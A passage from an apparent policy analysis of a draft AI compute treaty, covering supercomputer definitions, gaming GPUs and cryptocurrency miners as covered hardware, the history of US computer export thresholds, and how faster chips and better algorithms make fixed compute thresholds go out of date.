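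Emulating 64-bit arithmetic on 8-bit units doesn't distort TPP, because each 64-bit result takes at least twelve 8-bit multiplications, which use at least 96 bits of capacity. The B200 scores 36,000 with its 8-bit units and about 8,400 at its best emulated speed, and TPP uses the highest score. Researchers are already moving to shorter formats. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (2026) uses 4-bit units.

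### The US definition of a supercomputer

US export controls define a supercomputer by its speed at high precision and its physical size. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Definitions of Terms* (August 2026 text), it is a computing system with a maximum theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, "within a 41,600 ft³ or smaller envelope". The Bureau's example is 6,400 square feet of floor with racks 6.5 feet high. The envelope may include the empty space between racks and extend over adjacent floors.

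The Bureau introduced this definition in October 2022 for a ban on supplying Chinese supercomputers. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) explains that the ban also covers many chips and computers less advanced than those in 3A090, if the exporter knows they will go into such a machine. The same rule tightened controls on 28 Chinese organizations with suspected links to supercomputers for nuclear weapons research and other military work. The definition was reasonable for that purpose because weapons simulations need high precision.

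This definition of "supercomputer" treats AI data centers inconsistently. An H100 has the same 64-bit speed as a GH200, so about 1,500 H100s reach 100 petaflops. At 32 to a rack, they fill 47 racks, which fit easily within the definition's size limit. A treaty that exempted supercomputers under this definition would exempt nearly every large H100 cluster.

Reaching 100 petaflops at 64 bits takes about 77,000 B300s. The envelope has room for at most 400 racks of 72, or 28,800 chips, so even a full one would not qualify at 64 bits. It would qualify at 32 bits, where 2,500 B300s are enough because each performs roughly 80 trillion operations per second. Google publishes only 16-bit and 8-bit speeds for its TPU v6e, so an outsider couldn't apply either test from the datasheet.

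The wording also doesn't specify which 64-bit speed counts. According to LLNL, El Dorado at Sandia National Laboratories, a smaller relative of El Capitan, has 1,536 MI300As and a 64-bit peak of 96.3 petaflops. That is just under the limit and reflects the 61.3 trillion operations per second that each chip reaches on general calculations. Each chip is twice as fast at matrix multiplication, which puts El Dorado at about 188 petaflops, well over the limit.

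Emulation widens the gap. Nvidia advertises 200 trillion emulated 64-bit operations per second for Rubin, about six times its native speed. To reach 100 petaflops, a Rubin system would need 500 chips at the emulated speed and about 3,000 at the native speed.

A declaration shouldn't copy the limit on volume either. An operator could space its racks further apart, so that no single envelope held 100 petaflops, and still connect them all with optical cables. The US rule of November 2026 avoids these problems. It adds up TPP, as Morrison Foerster describes, and sets no limit on volume.

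### Sharing time between simulation and AI

A laboratory might argue that its machine spends nearly all its time on simulation, but this would be hard to check from system descriptions or lists of awards. LLNL describes El Capitan as designed for "large-scale simulation and modeling", but its system pages list the hardware without giving hours for each kind of work. The US Department of Energy's INCITE program awards up to 60 percent of the time on the largest open machines at Oak Ridge and Argonne, project by project. One project may simulate a fluid and then train a neural network on the results, so even a full list of awards wouldn't cleanly separate simulation from AI work.

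Better figures on how supercomputers divide their time wouldn't justify exempting them. One percent of a year is about 88 hours, enough for El Capitan to complete 13 runs of 10²⁴ operations. The figures could help a verifier decide which machines to check first, but they can't show that a machine is harmless.

### Machines that nobody may inspect

The draft treaty's *Article II* names "every supercomputer" as an example of a covered cluster. Read literally, this example is broader than the definition, which counts only AI chips. Japan's Fugaku has about 159,000 CPUs and no accelerators. Each CPU has a TPP of only about 216, but together they come to roughly 2,200 H100-equivalents. The article would be clearer if it dropped the phrase and stated whether CPUs count toward the total.

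There is a strong case for counting all scientific supercomputers that have accelerators. A weapons laboratory has secure buildings, skilled staff and a government used to keeping the laboratory's work secret, so if such laboratories were exempt, they would be an obvious place to hide a prohibited run.

The laboratories have good reasons to object to inspection. El Capitan is in LLNL's Secure Computing Facility and serves the Advanced Simulation and Computing program, which supports the US nuclear stockpile. Job logs or code could reveal how weapons work, and even the timing of large jobs might show when designers were working on a problem. No nuclear-armed state is likely to let its weapons codes be re-run on a shared computer.

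Listing the hardware but not the jobs it runs would be a small concession for the United States, because LLNL already publishes El Capitan's chip model, network and peak power. It may be a larger concession for China, because Chinese operators have largely stopped entering their newest machines in the TOP500, and a declaration could expose suppliers to US penalties. The parties would probably have to promise not to use declarations to enforce export controls.

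Nuclear safeguards offer a precedent for this kind of list. Under the IAEA's model agreement of 1972, a state may withdraw nuclear material from safeguards for a permitted military use, such as submarine propulsion. It must keep the agency informed of the material's total quantity and composition, but it need not reveal classified details of how the material is used. A compute agreement could similarly let each country exempt a few named machines from checks on the jobs they run, up to a fixed total in H100-equivalents.

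Inspectors could confirm the chips' scores without entering a classified building by testing a sample of the 4,608 MI300As in Tuolumne, an unclassified machine at LLNL that uses the same nodes as El Capitan. They would still need some access to count El Capitan's chips, perhaps when the chips arrive and before the laboratory installs them.

None of this would show what El Capitan was running. At 8 bits and 50 percent utilization, it could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, more than 1,000 times the draft treaty's limit. One way to reduce the risk would be to permanently cut the circuits for formats below 32 bits. An MI300A would then train at a sixteenth of its 8-bit speed, so El Capitan would need about four days for a prohibited run instead of 6.4 hours. That is too small a gain for a machine of this size, though the slowdown would matter more for a smaller one. Cutting the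 circuits would also rule out emulation and, on a chip like the B300, remove most of the useful 64-bit performance.

The fixed total is therefore the main protection, and rivals would have to decide how much secret computing capacity they can tolerate in each other's laboratories. If they can tolerate none, classified simulations would have to move to hardware that is poorly suited to training AI, which for now means mostly CPUs.

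## Do graphics cards and cryptocurrency miners count?

Some gaming cards now exceed 4,800 TPP, the level at which US export controls begin to cover chips sold for desktops. The table uses Nvidia's published speeds for its gaming cards, along with figures for workstation and data-center cards. The last column gives each card's 16-bit speed, in trillions of operations per second, when it adds up results at 32-bit precision.

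| Card | Sold for | TPP | Memory | Memory bandwidth | 16-bit speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5080 | Gaming | 3,602 | 16 GB | 960 GB/s | 113 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | 5,285 | 24 GB | 1,008 GB/s | 165 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | 6,704 | 32 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 210 |
| RTX 6000 Ada | Workstations | 5,828 | 48 GB | 960 GB/s | 364 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | Workstations | 8,061 | 96 GB | 1,792 GB/s | 504 |
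| L40S | Data centers | 5,864 | 48 GB | 864 GB/s | 362 |
| H100 | Data centers | 15,840 | 80 GB | 3,350 GB/s | 990 |

A matrix multiplication adds up thousands of products, and if the chip keeps the running total at 16 bits, small additions can be lost. Developers therefore usually train with 32-bit totals, which Nvidia's gaming cards handle at half speed. The RTX 6000 Ada and L40S use the same silicon as the RTX 4090 but don't have this limit. TPP is based on a chip's highest speed, so it rates the RTX 4090 at a third of an H100, although the card would train with 32-bit totals at only a sixth of an H100's speed.

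Manufacturers are unlikely to remove the matrix units from gaming cards, because games use them. Nvidia's DLSS software runs a neural network to sharpen each frame, and its Neural Radiance Cache trains small networks on live game data to estimate indirect light. Under the draft treaty's broad definition, playing a game that uses the cache would technically be a training run. The run would be far too small to regulate, but it shows that graphics and AI are no longer separate uses.

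### One piece of silicon under two rules

The October 2023 exemption for consumer chips doesn't extend to data-center cards of similar speed. The L40S needs a full license for export to China, and Lenovo Press lists it as unavailable in China, Hong Kong and Macau.

Two cards that Nvidia made for China show how much the distinction between data-center and gaming cards matters. Both use the RTX 4090's 608.5-square-millimeter die. The L20 is a data-center card, so its performance density had to stay below 3.2, which limits a die of that size to a TPP of about 1,950. Its TPP is 1,912. Because the RTX 4090D is a gaming card, only the TPP limit of 4,800 applied, and its TPP is 4,707, about two and a half times the L20's.

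Nvidia made the RTX 4090D by disabling 14 of the RTX 4090's 128 processor blocks. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* reports that the card is about 10 percent slower than the original at AI work, and that owners could overclock it to make up the difference. Running it at about 2,830 megahertz instead of 2,520 would raise its score to the original's 5,285. Jon Peddie Research's *Nvidia 24GB RTX 4090D Dragon for China* notes that a data center could presumably buy 12 percent more cards instead.

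The RTX 5090D followed in 2025 with a different kind of cut. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, its specifications are virtually identical to the RTX 5090's, including the clock speeds, but its advertised AI speed falls from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second. Those are 4-bit figures with sparsity, so:

TPP = (2,375 ÷ 2) × 4 = 4,750

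An inspector who checked only core count and clock speed couldn't tell the two cards apart. That August, Nvidia released a second version with 24 gigabytes of memory and 1,344 GB/s of bandwidth, just under the 1,400 GB/s limit that US officials had given Intel.

These cards stay exempt however many a buyer combines. PC Gamer's *US Gov sanctions won't impact Nvidia's RTX 4090D shipping to China* notes that building the RTX 4090D into a larger system wouldn't bring it under the controls. The November 2026 rule adds up TPP across a data center, but Morrison Foerster describes it as covering chips and computers in the controlled categories, so RTX 4090Ds would presumably add nothing to the total. Under the draft treaty, however, 54 RTX 4090Ds in one place would be a covered cluster.

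### Training on cards without fast links

The first difficulty with training on graphics cards is their limited memory. A 70-billion-parameter model fits on 14 H100s during training but needs 35 RTX 5090s or 47 RTX 4090s. Splitting a model over more cards increases the traffic between them, and their connections are slow. The L40S exchanges data at 64 GB/s over the server's standard PCIe slots, according to Cisco's *NVIDIA L40S*, and the RTX 4090 uses the same generation of PCIe. An H100 has 900 GB/s of NVLink.

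Nvidia's driver also prevents RTX 4090s from sending data directly to one another, so the data has to pass through the server's main memory. In April 2024, tiny corp, a small American computer maker, published a modified driver that allowed direct transfers.

The RTX PRO 6000 has far fewer of these problems. It has no penalty for 32-bit totals, and it has more memory than an H100, so 12 of them can hold the 70-billion-parameter model in training. A server with eight could train a 48-billion-parameter model as one of DiLoCo's islands. Nvidia calls the card a workstation product, but that would be a weak reason to leave it out of a declaration.

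Gaming cards have ended up in AI servers too. RTX 4090 cards are normally too thick for several to fit in one server, and their fans blow hot air around inside the case. In late 2023, after the new US export controls, workshops in China began moving the cards' processors and memory chips onto new circuit boards with slimmer coolers that push the air out of the back. Some later conversions have 48 gigabytes of memory, twice the original amount. A verifier therefore shouldn't rely on the name printed on a card.

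Some owners rent out gaming cards without rebuilding them. The rental marketplace Vast.ai lists the card on its page *RTX 4090* for between $0.06 and $2.00 an hour. Since late 2017, Nvidia's software license for gaming cards has prohibited their use in data centers, except for blockchain processing. The license may discourage large companies, but it seems to have little effect on smaller ones, given the number of gaming cards for rent.

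### Should a declaration include them?

Koopmanschap and Barten exclude consumer GPUs and CPUs from their analysis and leave the question of whether such chips could undermine an agreement to later research. Part of their reason is that general-purpose and older chips lack the built-in security that some monitoring methods need. But they also warn that faster hardware and low-bandwidth training will let a given amount of computation run on consumer GPUs, so the exclusion looks more like a way to keep their study manageable than a recommendation for a treaty.

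The draft treaty takes nearly the opposite position. It lists GPUs among AI chips and adds up the capacity of everything in one place, so 48 RTX 4090s, 38 RTX 5090s or 32 RTX PRO 6000s would exceed its threshold of 16 H100s. Its drafters say in their commentary at If Anyone Builds It that nobody would accidentally cross this threshold with a few old gaming consoles. They are right by a wide margin, since a PlayStation 5 would score roughly 330 and a covered cluster would need nearly 770 of them.

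An internet café with 71 gaming computers, each with an RTX 5080, would be a covered cluster, and its owner would need permission to move a machine. Exempting these cards loses very little, because together they would need about 13 years to perform 10²⁴ operations at 16 bits and 30 percent utilization.

A sensible exemption might cover graphics cards in computers that people sit in front of, up to a limit per site. It would exempt a gaming café and the designers' computers at an architecture firm, but cards that people use remotely would still count. Without the limit, someone could claim the exemption for a warehouse full of machines by putting a keyboard beside each one. Exempting everything other than data centers would work less well, because cryptocurrency miners have run thousands of GPUs on metal shelves in sheds.

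### Render farms and cloud gaming

A render farm computes the images for a film or advertisement, and a cloud gaming service runs games on its own servers and streams the picture to players. Both use racks of graphics cards. Supermicro's *NVIDIA L40S Systems* lists servers with up to 10 L40S cards and a blade enclosure with up to 20. Three full enclosures would exceed the draft treaty's threshold. The L40S has four monitor sockets, but Supermicro recommends it for generative AI, so a monitor socket isn't evidence that a card is for graphics.

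Suppose a film studio has 2,000 RTX PRO 6000s. At 16 bits and 30 percent utilization, a low figure to allow for the slow links between cards, they would perform 10²⁴ operations, enough for a prohibited run, in about 38 days. The same number of RTX 4090s would take about 117 days, so a studio with either card could complete the run between two film projects.

Converting a render farm to AI training is probably slower than converting a chatbot hall, because rendering doesn't need a fast network. Each server can work on its own frame for minutes or hours and send back only the finished image. The studio would have to install network cards and switches, or train over its existing network with a method like DiLoCo. A verifier could reasonably visit less often if the network is slow, provided the cards are on the register.

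Cloud gaming has many players in the evening and few before breakfast, so some of its cards are free for several hours a night. It also conflicts with one of the draft treaty's suggested remedies, which is to move small clusters into larger, monitored data centers and have the owners use their chips remotely. A studio could accept this, since a frame can arrive a second late. But players notice delays of a few hundredths of a second, so gaming servers have to stay fairly close to their customers.

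Inspectors should also count physical cards, because an operator can divide one RTX PRO 6000 into as many as four isolated GPUs, each for a different customer. A list taken from the management software could therefore show 8,000 GPUs in a hall that has 2,000 cards.

### Bitcoin machines and Ether miners

Cryptocurrency miners compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared ledger. Each miner's computer combines the block with a trial number, scrambles the result into a fixed-length code called a hash, and checks whether the hash is below a target. If it isn't, the computer tries another number. The first miner to find a hash below the target receives new coins.

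Bitcoin uses a hash function called SHA-256, which consists of additions, bit shifts and logical operations on 32-bit numbers. Miners run it on chips with those operations wired into the silicon. Bitmain's Antminer S21, a typical recent machine, computes about 200 trillion hashes per second and draws 3.5 kilowatts. Its chips can't load another program or perform multiply-accumulate operations, so their TPP is zero and they can't train or run an AI model. Testing one unit of each type of machine would be enough to rule them out as AI compute.

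Ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, was different. Its designers wanted ordinary people to be able to mine it, so each attempt read 64 random pieces of a large table, at 128 bytes apiece, and memory bandwidth set the pace. For the RTX 3090, a gaming card with 936 GB/s:

936 billion ÷ (64 × 128) ≈ 114 million attempts per second

GPUs were good at mining Ethereum, and miners bought them by the million. On September 15, 2022, Ethereum replaced mining with a system in which participants put up coins as a deposit. The network had been making roughly 900 trillion mining attempts per second, equivalent to nearly 8 million RTX 3090s. Measured by TPP, that many cards would equal about 1.1 million H100s. This is only a rough guide, since miners used many kinds of card, often with 12 gigabytes of memory or less, and sold a lot of them to gamers afterward.

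Some cryptocurrency miners have moved into AI. CoreWeave, now a large AI cloud company, started in 2017 by mining Ether. The Canadian miner HIVE had about 38,000 Nvidia data-center and workstation cards and began renting out some of them for AI and other computing. Because GPUs used for mining can be switched to AI, a declaration should list them by the same rules as any other cards.

### Nvidia's attempt to keep miners off gaming cards

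In 2021 gamers couldn't find graphics cards because miners were buying them, so Nvidia tried to separate the two groups. The RTX 3060, released that February, detected signs of Ether mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that a secure handshake between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit.

The original limiter lasted less than a month. In March, Nvidia accidentally published a test driver that removed the limit in some configurations. The company extended an improved version to other cards in May, but by August independent mining software could run the limited cards at about 70 percent of their full speed. In February 2022, hackers stole internal data from Nvidia and demanded that it remove the limiter. That May, the mining company NiceHash released software that restored full speed on most affected cards, four months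 before Ether mining ended.

Nvidia also sold cards made only for mining, called CMP, which had no monitor sockets. They brought in $550 million in the financial year that ended in January 2022, compared with more than $12 billion from gaming. Miners had good reason to prefer gaming cards, because they could resell them to gamers. The fastest CMP model used the same silicon as the A100 but performed ordinary multiply-accumulates very slowly. Hobbyists found that programs ran many times faster on it if they did the multiplication and addition as separate steps.

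The failure of Nvidia's mining limiter is discouraging evidence for an agreement that relies on manufacturers to block AI training on graphics cards. Nvidia controlled the chip, firmware and driver, and it had to recognize only one well-known algorithm. Training programs vary much more, and developers can change them. The people who defeated the limiter stood to gain a few dollars per card per day, and a state could have much stronger motives. The limiter still made mining less convenient for over a year, so a similar limit might be useful as a delay.

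### Mines that become AI data centers

A Bitcoin mine has no declarable chips, but it does have a large grid connection, which AI companies may otherwise wait years to get. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 American mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, the largest at up to 500 megawatts. That capacity would power roughly 10 million H100s at about a kilowatt each.

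Several mining companies have already put this to use:

- In June 2024 Core Scientific agreed to host CoreWeave's GPUs for 12 years, with about 200 megawatts for the equipment. By February 2025 its contracts with CoreWeave had grown to about 590 megawatts.
- Galaxy Digital bought the Helios mine in Texas in December 2022. By August 2025 CoreWeave had committed to take all 800 megawatts of the site's approved power.
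- In November 2025 the Bitcoin miner IREN signed a $9.7 billion contract to supply Microsoft with Nvidia GPUs at its 750-megawatt site in Childress, Texas.

Converting a cryptocurrency mine into an AI data center takes many months. Mining machines can sit in sheds with large fans, and their owners can switch them off when electricity is expensive. AI servers need much better cooling, fast data lines and usually backup power, so companies often build new halls on the site and keep little more than the land and the grid connection. The work gives a verifier time to notice, but a state that already had the accelerators in storage would save years by using a mine instead of a new site.

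A declaration should therefore list large cryptocurrency mines among its buildings, even though they have no chips to report. This would take little work, since the United States has only 137 of them. The owner would state the site's electrical capacity and give notice before any accelerators arrived.

Cryptocurrency mines would also be good places to hide AI compute, since their steady power load looks much like a data center's. Bitcoin mining can be checked in an unusual way, because hashes below a given target prove that somebody made a certain number of attempts. The verifier could give the site a fresh code to include in its attempts and ask for the near misses, which miners already report to the pools that share out their income. If an operator declares that a mine uses 100 megawatts to run Antminer S21s, which need 17.5 joules per trillion attempts, the mine should make about 5.7 million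 trillion attempts per second.

The check isn't enough without inspection. A newer model, the S21 XP, needs only 13.5 joules per trillion hashes, so the same output could come from 77 megawatts and leave 23 megawatts for about 23,000 hidden H100s. The operator could also get some of the hashes from another mine. Inspectors would have to look at the machines, or at least a random sample of them, and compare the result with the meter reading.

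### Mining by matrix multiplication

Kaspa, a smaller currency that launched in 2021, already uses matrix multiplication. Between two ordinary hashes, each attempt multiplies a 64-by-64 table of 4-bit numbers by a list of 64 more, which takes 4,096 multiply-accumulates. Bitmain's Antminer KS3 makes 9.4 trillion attempts per second, or about 38,500 trillion multiply-accumulates. Applied literally, the export formula gives:

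2 × 38,500 × 4 = 308,000

That equals the score of 19 H100s, but the miner is a fixed-function machine that can't train anything. The numbers it multiplies come from one hash and go straight into the next, so the owner can't replace them with a model's parameters. A declaration that uses TPP should count only multiplications on data that the user can choose.

A different scheme would let the same computation serve both mining and AI. In 2025 the cryptographers Ilan Komargodski, Itamar Schen and Omri Weinstein proposed mining with whatever matrix multiplications the owner already needs, such as those that run a chatbot. The computer adds specially structured noise to both matrices, multiplies them, and hashes the intermediate results to look for a winning hash. It then subtracts the effect of the noise, which takes little computation, to recover the product the owner needed.

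The long-established mined currencies, including Bitcoin, Litecoin and Monero, don't work this way, and Bitcoin's miners would have to scrap their machines if it switched. If a currency that does work this way became valuable, its miners would buy the same accelerators as AI companies, and a register based on hardware would cover those accelerators without any change to its wording. A rule that exempted mining would have to specify whether a chatbot company that earns coins from its own calculations counts as a miner.

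## How fast does a fixed line go out of date?

Some gaming cards cross a limit meant for data-center chips, just as ordinary computers crossed a US limit on computer speed in the 1990s. Officials had set that limit to keep supercomputers away from foreign weapons designers. They kept raising it as ordinary computers reached it, and in 2006 they replaced the measure of speed.

### Composite Theoretical Performance

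From August 1991 to April 2006, US officials rated computers by Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Like TPP, CTP was a theoretical peak, and it counted operations on short numbers as well as long ones. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2003), exporters in 1992 needed a license for any computer above 195 MTOPS. By 2001, most new desktops scored between 2,000 and 6,000 MTOPS.

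The table shows the main increases. From 1996, the figures are for a group of countries that included China, Russia and India.

| Year | Limit in MTOPS |
| --- | --- |
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) |
| 1999 | 12,300 (still 2,000 for military buyers) |
| 2000 | 28,000 |
| 2001 | 85,000 |
| 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose nearly a thousandfold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The Commerce Department explained in a chapter of its annual report, *High Performance Computers* (2002), that it wanted each limit to be just above what a buyer of concern could already get from suppliers outside the United States.

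This makes sense for trade, because a license requirement achieves little if the buyer can get the same machine elsewhere. But the machines didn't become less useful to weapons designers as they became more common. McLoughlin and Fergusson repeat a popular anecdote that engineers designed the F-22 fighter on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. By 2002, an exporter could send China a computer almost 200 times as fast without a license. Foreign competition doesn't matter for a declaration, so wide availability is a reason to simplify a chip's paperwork but a poor reason to leave the chip out.

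Some limits didn't move at all. In 2002, the limit for countries such as Iran and North Korea was still 6 MTOPS, about the speed of Intel's 386 processor from 1985, which amounted to a ban on nearly every computer. When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote the rules in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), it found an old figure of 500 MTOPS in a rule on license processing. Officials had "repeatedly overlooked" the figure while raising the main limit. A treaty should probably state each number in one place and have its other articles refer to that place.

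Clusters were a bigger problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, found that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, when the limit was 28,000. Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told the auditors that expertise in building clusters was available worldwide, including in China and India, although running a cluster was harder than building one. Three weeks after the report, the Clinton administration announced the increase to 85,000.

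An export official sees only the machine in the shipment, so a limit on individual machines could not account for clusters. Clusters are easier to account for in a declaration, because a verifier with an inventory can add up everything on a site.

### Adjusted Peak Performance

Cheap processors had meanwhile gained circuits for video and sound, which work on short numbers. The Bureau found that counting those operations overstated some machines' scientific ability by as much as a factor of two. CTP had also become hard to calculate and sometimes required a manufacturer's confidential data. Its replacement, Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), counts only additions and multiplications on numbers of at least 64 bits:

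R = operations per clock cycle × clock speed

APP = W₁ × R₁ + W₂ × R₂ + … + Wₙ × Rₙ

The sum has one term for each of the computer's n processors. The weight W is 0.9 for a vector processor, which applies one instruction to a whole list of numbers, and 0.3 for any other kind. The weights roughly reflect the share of peak speed that each kind achieved on real programs. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), or trillions of weighted operations per second. The first limit was 0.75 WT.

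The Bureau published worked examples in *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006). Each AMD Opteron processor in a Cray XT3 supercomputer performs two operations per cycle at 2.6 gigahertz, or 5.2 billion per second, and scores 0.00156 WT. An XT3 with 4,096 of them scores 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. If an operator instead put 4,096 Opterons of the same speed into 1,024 ordinary servers connected by Ethernet, the cluster would score 0.00624 WT, because APP counts only the fastest server in a cluster that uses a standard network.

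In effect, officials had given up on controlling clusters built from ordinary parts. A declaration can't copy this rule, because InfiniBand also counts as a standard network, so 10,000 H100s linked by it would score the same as one server.

The Bureau's guide also requires a rating to be easy to complete, independent of software, open to government audit, and able to produce a single number for each computer. APP and TPP both meet these requirements, but a rating can do so and still measure the wrong thing. Nvidia's B300 has an APP of only about 0.39 WT, because it performs just 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second. An H100 scores about 20 WT. Even the weakest processor in AMD's EPYC 4005 series, for small servers, scores 0.4665 WT in the ratings AMD (2026) publishes for exporters.

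When APP left out short numbers in 2006, it fixed a real flaw. Neural networks later came to rely on short numbers, and the Bureau had to count them in its 2022 AI chip rules. Changing the APP limit could not have solved this, because APP would still have left them out. An agreement therefore needs a way to replace its metric as well as its thresholds.

The APP limit also went up repeatedly. It rose from 12.5 to 16 WT in September 2017 (WorldECR, 2017) and reached 70 WT in 2023, more than 90 times the original 0.75 WT. The original limit would now be far too low, since 25 of the 27 processors in AMD's EPYC 9005 series exceed it on their own, and the fastest scores 5.391 WT.

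### Faster chips

AI accelerators are also improving quickly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the speed of 16-bit arithmetic on Nvidia's data-center GPUs doubles every 1.43 years, which is a 4.3-fold increase in three years. They estimate that 32-bit speed doubles every 1.67 years, and memory size and bandwidth every 3.3 to 3.4 years. A limit on memory bandwidth would therefore need revising less than half as often as one on TPP.

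A limit in megawatts goes out of date almost as fast as a limit on TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that power use per chip doubles only about every 15 years, so a 1-megawatt data center that replaced all its GPUs after three years could do roughly 3.7 times as much computation with the same power.

Gaming cards have improved more slowly, at least at the top of the range. The RTX 5090 came out 27 months after the RTX 4090, and its TPP is only 27 percent higher. A review that applied the data-center trend to every chip would raise the limit for gaming cards too fast.

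Faster hardware makes a fixed definition too broad. Four chips that are each 4.3 times as fast as an H100 would exceed the draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Four GPUs fit in a large workstation, so the rule would begin to cover individual researchers and small design firms. It would still cover everything it was meant to cover, because 16 H100-equivalents can do the same amount of arithmetic whichever chips provide them.

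### Better algorithms

Algorithms improve too, so developers need less computation each year to reach a given capability. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. Suppose that training a dangerous model today takes 10,000 H100s running for four months. After three years at that rate, the same job in the same time would take:

10,000 ÷ 6³ = 10,000 ÷ 216 ≈ 46 H100s

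The last column of the table also lets the chips improve, with speed doubling every 1.43 years.

| Years from now | H100s needed | Chips needed if they also get faster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1,667 | 1,027 |
| 2 | 278 | 105 |
| 3 | 46 | 11 |

The hardware needed for the job shrinks from a data center that satellites can reliably detect to two servers. A fixed threshold of 1,000 H100s would be comfortably low in the first year but useless by the third.

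These figures depend on the rate. At threefold a year, the job would still take about 370 H100s after three years, and at tenfold it would take 10. The rate may also change over time. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index of model capabilities grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, and dates the change to April 2024. The index measures what models can do, not how efficiently developers train them, so it is only indirect evidence about the rate. A secret project would get the full benefit only if it knew the best methods, and leading companies no longer publish all of theirs.

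Recent models suggest that algorithmic progress can quickly put a fixed line out of date. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the company's 2026 Claude models took under 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that recent gains in capabilities had come mostly from algorithmic progress, and that public estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high. 10,000 H100s running at 8-bit precision and 50 percent utilization can perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months.

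President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a level no known model had then reached. If the order were still in force, most of Anthropic's 2026 models would not have to be reported. Their training compute is also far below the level at which *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit training.

Faster chips are a reason to raise thresholds, so that small owners don't have to file, but better algorithms are a reason to lower them, so that dangerous projects still have to. On these estimates, the effect of algorithms is much stronger, at sixfold a year compared with about 1.6-fold for chips. When officials revised the old computer limits, they were responding mainly to faster hardware and nearly always raised them. Negotiators who did the same with an AI threshold would probably move it in the wrong direction.

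Lowering the threshold makes hidden sites harder to find, so delaying the need to lower it has some value. Koopmanschap and Barten suggest studying whether bans on some research could slow the fall in the threshold, but they don't estimate how much time this would gain.

### Reviews and the bargaining they reopen

Setting a review date is one way to keep a definition current. The Bureau of Export Administration, which later became the Bureau of Industry and Security, did this in *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999). It promised to review the 20,000 MTOPS limit for a middle group of countries within six months and said it expected to raise the limit to between 32,000 and 36,000. The new limit, in 2000, was 33,000.

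That review went smoothly because one government controlled the number. International reviews take longer. The United States coordinates its computer limits through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of about 40 countries that meets every December. It did not adopt some of the changes from the December 2021 meeting, including those to the computer controls, until February 2023 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023). If the hardware needed for a given capability shrinks sixfold a year, it falls to an eighth in those 14 months.

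Every revision also gives the parties something to bargain over. When the United States raised its supercomputer limit to 2,000 MTOPS in 1993 without Japan's agreement, Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. The European Union later formally complained about another increase. After the increase to 190,000, State Department officials told the GAO that acting alone might make it harder to reach agreement on other export controls.

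These disputes were between allies who wanted to sell more computers. Rivals in an AI agreement would have more at stake. A state with thousands of chips in sites just below the threshold would lose most if the threshold were lowered, and could block the change or demand an unrelated concession.

### Letting experts set the number

Another option is to give a technical body the power to amend the definition. The APP formula came from a technical body, the Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee, whose members represent government and the computer industry, and the Wassenaar members accepted it unanimously. But the committee could only advise, and its industry members came from companies that sold the computers in question.

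According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), the increase to 190,000 MTOPS began with a letter from a coalition of computer companies. Officials told the auditors they had not formally studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally.

The draft treaty goes further by letting its international body change the cluster threshold, which would be much faster than amending the treaty. But a lower threshold opens new sites to inspection, so governments will want a veto, and they would then have to bargain over each change again. They might accept a body that could move the threshold only within a range they had agreed in advance, such as 8 to 100 H100-equivalents.

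### A line that moves with the largest systems

A threshold could instead be a fraction of the largest known system, so that it changes without a vote. US officials once did something similar when they considered Chinese clusters in the TOP500 ranking in choosing 0.75 WT. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the officials hadn't documented how they reached that figure, and had relied on a ranking whose entries come from the machines' owners. It also found that 28 of the 29 computers that Commerce had licensed with extensive conditions since 2002 would no longer need a license under the new threshold. The change of units made it hard to see that the control had been loosened, so anyone who replaces a metric should publish the old and new scores of the same machines.

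A relative threshold would work badly for a declaration. Suppose it is 1 percent of the largest known cluster, and that cluster grows from 100,000 H100-equivalents to a million. The threshold then rises from 1,000 to 10,000 while better algorithms make small sites more dangerous. States could also influence the threshold by advertising or concealing their largest machines. A relative threshold is better suited to a rule for monitoring only the leading developers.

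### Naming the chips

A list of named chip models is easy to apply and can grow one entry at a time. The GAO considered a similar approach in 2000, classifying computers by processor type. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, it had doubts because experts had no agreed definition of a processor, the method might be no more accurate than MTOPS, and unusual machines would need exceptions.

Model numbers are a firmer way to define AI chips, but a list of them will always lag behind the market unless new models count as AI chips by default until someone tests them. Disputes would then be about individual products, which is easier to manage than renegotiating a formula. But a list only determines which chips count, so it can't correct for better algorithms, which change how many chips a dangerous project needs.

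### Writing the changes in advance

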